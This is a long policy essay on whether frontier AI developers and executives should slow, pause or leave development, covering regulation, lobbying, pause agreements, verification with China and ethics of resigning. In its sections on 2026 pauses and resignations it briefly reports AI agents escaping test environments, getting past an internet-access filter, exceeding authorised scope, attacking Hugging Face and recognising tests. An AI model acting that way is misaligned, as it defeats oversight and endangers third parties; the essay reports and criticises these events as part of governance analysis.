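Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the transparency laws that followed: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These laws make developers disclose safety procedures and report critical incidents, but none of them would slow developers down. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed up to a comparable federal or European framework. In September 2026 the three laws' lead authors wrote to the frontier developers. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), says that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

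OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it has spent at least $90,000 in the past year promoting data centres in California. These totals don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation. Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

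Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated his own money, not the company's. Anyone judging whether OpenAI's leaders want binding rules still has to weigh his donations against the chief scientist's statements, and the donations probably had more effect on legislators. Anthropic's record is better, and its main flaw is the October draft. Google's and Meta's records are worse, since both companies opposed SB 1047 and neither has matched Amodei's proposals.

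### Bad rules and captured rules

Amodei writes in a footnote to his June essay that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, those that mattered little could take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy in a week, but Congress may take years to fix a law. This is a reason to prefer rules that specify an outcome and let a competent agency update the details. It is a reason to have no rules only if the mistakes would do more damage than the race the rules would interrupt.

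Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that regulating models case by case must fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams quotes them as saying the result could be "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval. They may well be right that the danger can't be reliably judged, but an executive who accepts that has a reason to ask for a stricter law that blocks any model nobody can evaluate.

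The framework behind Anthropic's sample legislation would exempt most start-ups, despite the common suspicion that AI leaders want rules in order to keep newcomers out. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the draft sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ operations of total training computation. The California and New York laws set it at 10²⁶, and today's leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much as Anthropic's threshold. That threshold alone could cover many smaller firms, but under the framework the rules would apply only to developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The suspicion would be justified if the final bill kept the low threshold and dropped those conditions.

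The proposed speed limit would probably hurt leaders more than followers. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that had to wait 90 days before using its best model to develop the next one could lose most of its lead. Critics have accused him both of trying to freeze a race he is winning and of making others wait while he catches up. At most one of these accusations can be true, and neither would show that the rule is bad, just as a law requiring good brakes would make other road users safer even if it benefited a lorry company that already had them.

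The regulator could also abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei's June essay asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government can also already shut models down without a new law. In June, the White House used national security powers to keep Anthropic's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. A law that set out grounds, procedures and appeals would restrict such decisions as well as authorise them.

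Congress might instead pass a federal law that removes more protection than it adds. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An executive who says he supports "federal regulation" has therefore said little, because he could support a bill that raises the risk.

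### Bans, and a promise to stop if others do

Other people have asked for much more. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. No head of a frontier developer was among the prominent signatories. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go further by banning superintelligent AI permanently and pausing the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

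A stated probability of 25 percent does not oblige Amodei to back a permanent ban. He thinks AI will cure diseases, and he can reasonably want the option of building superintelligence once someone knows how to do it safely. It is harder to see why he could not accept the October 2025 statement, which requires developers to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which lets the company continue until it is convinced of that. But Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

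Protesters have asked for something smaller, a promise to stop if rivals stop. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get such a promise from Hassabis. The usual reason for not stopping is that a less careful company would take the lead, but a company that made this promise would never have to stop alone.

In the earlier example of two racing companies, each executive did better when both held back than when both raced, however much he valued winning. If he promises to hold back only if his rival does too, he avoids the danger of holding back alone and has to compare only those two outcomes. If he values winning highly, he will still be tempted to cheat once his rival has stopped, so the promise has to come with inspections.

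Careless wording would make such promises useless. If five companies each promise to stop after the other four have stopped, all five can keep their promises without ever stopping. The companies need a shared trigger, like the one in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Its member states agree to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined. AI companies could likewise sign an agreement that takes effect on a fixed date after the last named developer has signed.

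*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, describes how AI developers could jointly pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper describes four options: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor and agree to act on its findings, or obey a law that requires them to test and pause. Companies could set up the first three without Congress, though competition law might get in the way of the contract and the shared auditor.

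No head of a frontier developer has made a conditional promise to pause that a rival could rely on. Hassabis has come closest. When an interviewer in Davos asked him in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, he said he thought so. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a related pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. That pledge applies when a rival is ahead, rather than when rivals agree to stop, and OpenAI has not acted on it. Altman and OpenAI say that pacing may become necessary at some point.

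Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. A pause that included China would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. If he would, he could make the conditional promise now. If he would not, competition is not Anthropic's reason for continuing, and Amodei would have to argue that the benefits and his confidence that AI can be made safe justify continuing despite a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

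### Verification and China

To enforce a pause, inspectors need a clear description of what is forbidden, a way to detect violations, and a penalty that takes effect before a company can win by cheating. A limit on very large training runs is the easiest to police, because such runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can find those buildings using satellite images and power bills.

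From outside, a data centre that is answering customers' questions looks the same as one in which a model is designing its successor. Verifying a limit on automated research therefore depends on people inside the company, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Bank supervisors already work this way. But so far the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, and the July letter admits that the world still lacks the tools to pace development across the whole frontier.

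Few people expect Chinese companies to let American evaluators into their laboratories. When Amodei called for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Hot Air reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The American government was no keener on a slowdown. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

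Amodei had doubted from the start that China would agree. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that, given the economic and military value of AI and the lack of any way to enforce a deal, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research who puts the chance of a hostile AI takeover at around 40 percent, disagreed in a published reply. He thinks the United States and China could verify and enforce an agreement to slow down. In his view, the best deals would be harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties but still workable, and some would be simple. For instance, each side could destroy a large share of its AI chips, which inspectors could confirm without reading any code. But he doubts that either government wants a deal enough.

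Greenblatt also thinks that Amodei's writing about authoritarian states makes agreement less likely. In the June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to its adversaries and put itself in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. A Chinese official who reads this beside an invitation to slow down together has some reason to suspect a trick. Amodei can answer that the chip controls give America the lead it would need to slow down at all, and that China would have no reason to negotiate if the two countries were level. Both points have force, so the chip controls partly conflict with the proposal for a joint slowdown. He might ease the conflict by saying which controls America should relax in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify.

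Beijing shows some signs of taking the danger seriously. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, and the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a road map towards AI that improves its own successors.

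How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Hot Air cites a Chinese model released in November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's Astra on one index, though a single index is a poor measure of a lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if Chinese companies had to advance the frontier themselves. If Amodei's figure is right, American companies could not slow down by "an extra year or two" and stay ahead unless China slowed down too. China might do so without a treaty, because followers move more slowly when they have less to copy and fewer chips.

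Greenblatt suggests another use for a lead in computing power: American companies could use only as much of it to make models more capable as their Chinese rivals do, and put the rest into safety. That would slow progress at the frontier without giving up the lead. He warns, however, that this may gain little time once AI systems do most of the research, and that a lead means little if a rival can steal the model. Slowing down therefore depends on protecting models from theft, and rules that require this protection are among the few that both Amodei and the people who fear China most should be able to support today.

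The China objection is a serious argument against a long American pause with no agreement and weak security, but not against mandatory testing, embedded evaluators or a 90-day waiting period. Even if all work stopped during the wait, it would use up at most half of a six-month lead. The objection also doesn't excuse anyone from pressing the American government to negotiate. The claim that China would never agree remains untested while the American president is refusing to slow down.

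### Is a year or two in proportion?

By the earlier break-even calculation, a two-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save more people now living than would die because of the delay. That reduction is small relative to a risk of 10 to 25 percent, and Amodei expects the extra time to reduce the risk "greatly", so the slowdown he asks for is not excessive.

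It may well be too short. Bostrom's formula gives the launch time for superintelligence that is best for people alive today, with no weight on future generations. The table applies the formula to Amodei's range, uses the present world death rate of 0.75 percent a year, and treats his whole range as the probability of extinction.

| Yearly fall in the risk from research | Best wait from 10% | Best wait from 25% |
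|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 years | 13.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

A wait of a year or two is right only if safety research is exceptionally productive. If "greatly" means that two years of work would halve the risk, the best wait is about five years starting from a 10 percent risk and more than seven starting from 25 percent. If extinction makes up only a quarter of Amodei's range, the waits in the table shrink to between zero and 2.7 years, although this treats every other catastrophe as harmless. His proposal is therefore defensible if most of his range refers to other catastrophes, but too small if his numbers mean what most journalists have taken them to mean. He could resolve this by saying how much of the 25 percent is extinction.

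The rules Amodei has proposed might also delay progress by less than the year or two he hopes for. If each significantly more capable model had to wait 60 to 90 days, it would take four to six such models to add up to a year's delay, and only if all other progress stopped during each wait. Other progress would continue, because engineers could keep working with the older models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says in Common Dreams that nothing Amodei proposes would prevent progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

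That is too strong, because under the fifth principle an agency could block models that pass a given level of capability for as long as it took their safety to catch up. But Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds, and the effect of the principle depends almost entirely on them. If the risk starts at 25 percent and research halves it every year, it would take more than three and a half years to reach Aaronson's limit of 2 percent. An agency that released the models after two years would be accepting a risk of about 6 percent.

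## Do the numbers require a company to stop alone, or an executive to leave?

Congress may take years to pass a law that slows AI development, and China may never agree to a treaty. In the meantime, an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent still has to decide whether to begin the next training run. His company could pause alone or leave frontier development altogether, or he could resign. These three acts have different effects, though protesters tend to ask for all of them.

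| Act | What stops | What carries on | How easily he could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pauses alone | Some training runs, tests or releases | Its sales and safety research, and its rivals' work | Within days |
| The company leaves frontier development | Its training of the most advanced models | Its rivals' work, perhaps with its former staff and chips | With difficulty, once the staff and chips have gone |
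| The executive resigns | His own work | The company, under somebody else | With difficulty, once a successor has the job |

Of the three options, a pause involves the least sacrifice and is the easiest to reverse, so a high stated probability is a reason to consider a pause first. Anyone who demands more has to explain why a pause would not be enough.

### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to help a rival that is ahead instead of competing with it, but only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

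The promise still stands, at least on paper. It was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, lists it among the commitments that survived. But Altman's *Our principles* (2026) leaves it out, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) notes. Altman writes instead that OpenAI will at times have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. He also commits to being open about any change in the company's principles, so he should announce it if OpenAI no longer intends to keep the promise.

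Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cites OpenAI's own prediction that AI might be able to do all of the work of AI research within 18 months. A rival at about the same level could therefore soon meet the clause's two-year condition, and Anthropic has better safety grades than OpenAI. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is ahead, so in a close race the clause applies only if OpenAI admits that it is losing.

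Anthropic's promise was stricter because it depended on the company's own safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old Responsible Scaling Policy required protections that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too powerful for those protections.

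Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The company now promises to match or surpass its rivals' safety efforts, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The company's main reason, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace".

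That is a fair argument against a long pause by a company whose rivals are just as advanced and less careful, but a poor one for training a model that the company cannot control. A ferry whose bow doors will not close is no safer because a competitor sails with its doors open. If every passenger would then board the competitor's ferry and drown, staying in port would save nobody, but the owner would need good evidence of that before sailing.

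Anthropic may also almost never have to pause under the new condition, because the few months that usually separate American frontier developers may not count as a significant lead. Matching rivals is also a low standard, since the best of them gets a C for safety.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post says readers had too easily come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to sail past the Sirens. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the pledge was always weaker than many people thought. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has now basically given up on hard commitments and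 will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and made no exception for rivals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, his promise conflicts with the February terms, which would let Anthropic continue if it had doubts about a model but no lead over its rivals. Anthropic revised the policy again in May 2026, so it could resolve the conflict by writing Amodei's promise into the next version.

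It is unclear how much the promise would slow Anthropic down. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and can now do 200. He said the company should perhaps drive at 90 and use the rest of the added speed to build the model in the right way. Driving at 90 would still be 50% faster than before. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year, so if 60 was last year's speed, the car would now be going about 120.

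### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in 2026 without an agreement or a law requiring it. They did so to add safeguards after their models broke out of test environments in the summer, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

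On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the filter on its internet access during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters reported a week later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

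The replaceability reply does not apply to faults like these. If OpenAI had stopped the July test in time, no rival's agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead. Even if somebody else would eventually build superintelligence, that does not excuse a company for running a poorly contained test now. When a company knows that its next step is unsafe, it has to pause, whatever its competitors are doing.

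The pauses seem to have been a modest competitive setback. OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it ranked above Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Google announced a new frontier model two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had also ruled out a share listing in 2026 over safety concerns. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, thought this might give Anthropic more room, and Anthropic went on to hold the largest share sale in history.

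It is hard to say how much of this the pauses caused, since Anthropic must have started work on Opus 5.5 well before September. OpenAI's business did not collapse either. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of that month. But these were short pauses by companies that had just had embarrassing accidents, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop for six months over a danger that had not yet appeared.

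A company that pauses alone can delay superintelligence only for as long as its lead lasts. If it is three months ahead and pauses for three months, everyone gets three more months of safety research. On the earlier figures, that would prevent many more expected deaths than it caused. After that, a rival's progress determines when superintelligence arrives, and a longer pause only gives the company more time to improve its own safeguards.

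An executive who believes those figures should therefore pause until rivals catch up, even if nobody joins him. He may pause for longer, but if his company does make the field safer, a very long pause could be a mistake, because rivals might eventually stop copying its precautions.

Christiano agrees that developers have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", including by slowing down, but he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

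### Leaving the race

The effect of leaving frontier development depends on how a company does it. If Anthropic sold its data centres to a rival and its researchers went to work there, AI development might speed up. If it kept both and worked only on safety, the field would have one fewer competitor and a large new research institute.

Anthropic's safety researchers would then have to study other companies' newest models, as some outsiders already do. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. None of the four develops frontier models. A company that had given up frontier training could do similar work, though it would depend on its former rivals for access.

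Anthropic would have to leave the field if Amodei came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, because a pause only helps with problems that time might solve. A company would also have to leave if it added more danger than it removed and could not fix this by slowing down. In most cases, slowing down would be worth trying first.

Otherwise, leaving is permitted but not required. Nobody has a duty to build superintelligence, and a company that stops doesn't have to prove that stopping will make the world better. But it would be a mistake for the company to leave in a way that hands its best people and equipment to someone more reckless.

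### What a company owes its shareholders

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November invested in a company that builds frontier models, and they might object if it stopped, but their legal case would be weak. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh the public good as well as shareholders' interests. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains that the board decides how much weight each gets. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A board that paused because its own scientists could not control a model would easily meet that standard.

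The same law gives the public very little power to demand a pause. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people who own no shares cannot sue under this rule even if the company might endanger their lives. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of $97.17, that is about 20,600 shares. Public-benefit status therefore allows executives to pause but does not oblige them to.

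It is also largely untested at this scale. The Los Angeles Times reports that few such corporations have ever listed their shares, and that those are much smaller than Anthropic. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the business, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the commercial board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by a campaign critical of the company.

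Money is a more serious constraint than the law. Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion that afternoon. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, he would lose about $2.3 billion on paper. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would greatly reduce his personal loss, but the promise is voluntary. His employees also own shares and might leave if the price fell.

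Listing could also make politicians less willing to support a pause, because once pension funds own the shares, a pause would cost ordinary savers money. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets", according to Direct Message News.

Anthropic warned investors about existential risk before they bought, and Amodei told them on the first day that business pressure would not sway him. If he later says his duty to shareholders prevents a pause, he will be wrong about the law and will have broken that promise.

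### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) contains the best-known philosophical example about refusing a harmful job. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he cannot find work, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects that he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

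A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doesn't dispute these results. He objects that, under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. George must also set aside the convictions he has built his life on whenever someone else's plans change which act has the best results. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and deepest commitments.

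Williams's example of George gives a worried AI researcher good grounds for leaving even if his replacement will be keener, but it does not show that he must leave. Williams was arguing against a theory that would require George to take the job. George could also decide, without losing his integrity, that slowing the research matters more to him than staying out of it.

Williams's appeal to integrity is less help to a chief executive deciding whether to stay or leave than it is to George. George had no part in creating the laboratory and hates what it makes. Amodei co-founded his company and believes in its purpose, so his integrity could be a reason to stay. But integrity in Williams's sense does not make a project right, since a committed weapons chemist would also be acting on his deepest convictions.

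High stakes can also outweigh a person's wish to have no part in something. In Williams's companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. Williams was inclined to think Jim should shoot. If an executive's resignation would raise the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected death toll would rise by 8.3 million, and his wish to have no part in the work could hardly justify resigning. If resigning would lower the risk by as much, his attachment to the company could not justify staying.

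### Accomplices and principals

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examine a related problem in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid workers fed and treated refugees in camps in Zaire that the killers largely controlled. The aid kept innocent people alive but also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed for a time.

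Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity always counts against an act but does not always make it wrong, because the good the act achieves can outweigh the complicity. How much blame a person deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much they contribute to it, whether they act knowingly and freely, and whether they share the wrongdoers' purpose.

Suppose that developing superintelligence at the present pace is wrong. Hubinger knows the danger better than almost anyone and chooses to stay at Anthropic, but he does not set the company's pace, and his work is meant to make its models safer. He can defend himself much as the doctors could. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who contribute to a wrong from those who plan and carry it out. A chief executive who orders a training run is in the second group, so Amodei cannot use the same defense.

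Their account of compromise also suggests that a worried employee should ask for something in return for staying. In a compromise, each side gives up something that matters to it in order to gain something else. A researcher who agrees to stay is compromising, rather than giving in, only if he gets something in return, such as the power to stop dangerous tests.

### Exit and voice

When an organisation goes wrong, people can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice (*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, 1970). Voice works better when the complainer can credibly threaten to leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If parents who are unhappy with a state school move their children to private ones, the school loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it. An AI company could decline in the same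 way if its most worried researchers resign.

Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation that harms the public. A parent who chooses a private school still lives among people who went to the state school, and someone who resigns from Anthropic is still exposed to its models. This gives an insider a reason to stay and try to change the organisation.

An executive who stays to limit harm can also find reasons never to leave. Hirschman discusses American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The worse an organisation's conduct becomes, the more easily a person can tell himself that he must stay to prevent something worse, so every failure becomes another reason to stay.

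A chief executive can order what an employee can only request. In a September *Saturday Night Live* sketch, a cast member playing Amodei told viewers, "I urge you to urge me to stop". The joke is that Amodei is one of the few people who could give that order himself. The Los Angeles Times reports that the line appeared on a protest sign outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

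A chief executive's power is limited because the board can dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A chief executive with that much support could probably impose a pause on a reluctant board. But Altman's staff wanted to keep building, and they might not have supported him if he had asked them to stop.

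An executive should usually order a change before he considers resigning. If his board blocked a pause he thought necessary to avoid an unjustifiable risk, he would have to leave, unless he had a realistic chance of reversing the decision. If he could order the pause but resigned to avoid facing his investors, he would leave somebody else to deal with the danger.

### Coxon, Hinton and Christiano

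Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months at Anthropic. He says in Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticizes both companies, so he probably wasn't trying to help one against the other.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He left because he expected it to happen, since people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Models were also becoming harder to monitor, and he called their ability to recognise tests "just a daily fact" of the work. He thought that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify continuing their work.

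Amodei published his call for an industry-wide slowdown four days later, and the Los Angeles Times describes it as a response to Coxon. Soon afterward, Altman promised to admit evaluators. Coxon probably sped up a debate that had already started. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google since Hassabis proposed a standards body in July.

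His resignation had less obvious effect on what Anthropic was building. David Sacks said the share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, but it went ahead ten weeks after Coxon resigned. Still, a researcher who had been at the company for four months reached more than 100 million people overnight. A chief executive who resigned for the same reasons would surely be heard too, though his successor might be less worried.

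Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with a normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." His departure did not stop Google's work, and the company released its Gemini models later that year. But his leaving gave the public an expert who no longer had an employer to protect. Because he was at the end of a long career, he gave up less than a younger researcher would have.

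The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He estimates the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. If both estimates are right, the risk rises to about 6 percent a year in the second and third years, so he does not have long to influence the company.

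Christiano resembles a George who accepts the job, but in the laboratory's safety office. He sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to hold back a release under the company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any release. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports that he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that the agreement required OpenAI to appoint another foundation-only director within a year, and that Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. It says the timing looks like public relations.

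OpenAI may have appointed Christiano for the wrong reasons and still get good advice from him. He asks the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the same standard can apply to his decision to join. If the committee delays a dangerous release or obtains stricter controls on internal tests, he was probably right to join. If OpenAI cites his presence to reassure the public and changes nothing, he should leave and explain why.

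### Conditions for staying

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he left. His departure did not stop the project, which tested its bomb the following July, but it showed that he had meant what he said about Germany. Most of his colleagues stayed, some out of scientific curiosity.

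An AI executive who says he stays to reduce the danger should be able to say in advance what would make him leave. Outsiders must be able to observe whether those conditions have been met. "If I lose confidence in our safety work" is too vague, because only he would know whether it had happened. Amodei could promise, for example, that Anthropic will not let its models run their own development until independent reviewers judge its alignment plan credible, and that he will resign if the board overrules him. Hubinger says there is no such plan yet, so this would be a demanding promise.

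Someone other than the company should decide whether a condition has been met. Embedded evaluators could do this if the company could not prevent them from publishing their verdict. Without an outside judge, Anthropic could drop a condition when keeping it becomes expensive, as it dropped its promise to pause.

The executive should also be able to point to decisions that would have gone differently without him, such as cancelling a profitable release or delaying a training run when a rival was close behind. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the kind of act to look for, though a company under investigation by state attorneys general might have done the same under almost any leader. He should also ask who would succeed him. If the likely successor is just as careful, fear of a less careful replacement is no reason to stay.

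Finally, Amodei should reduce his financial interest in whether the company pauses. He could make his promise to give away 80 percent of his shares irrevocable. He would still be very rich, and he might still overestimate how much the company needs him, but a pause would cost him much less.
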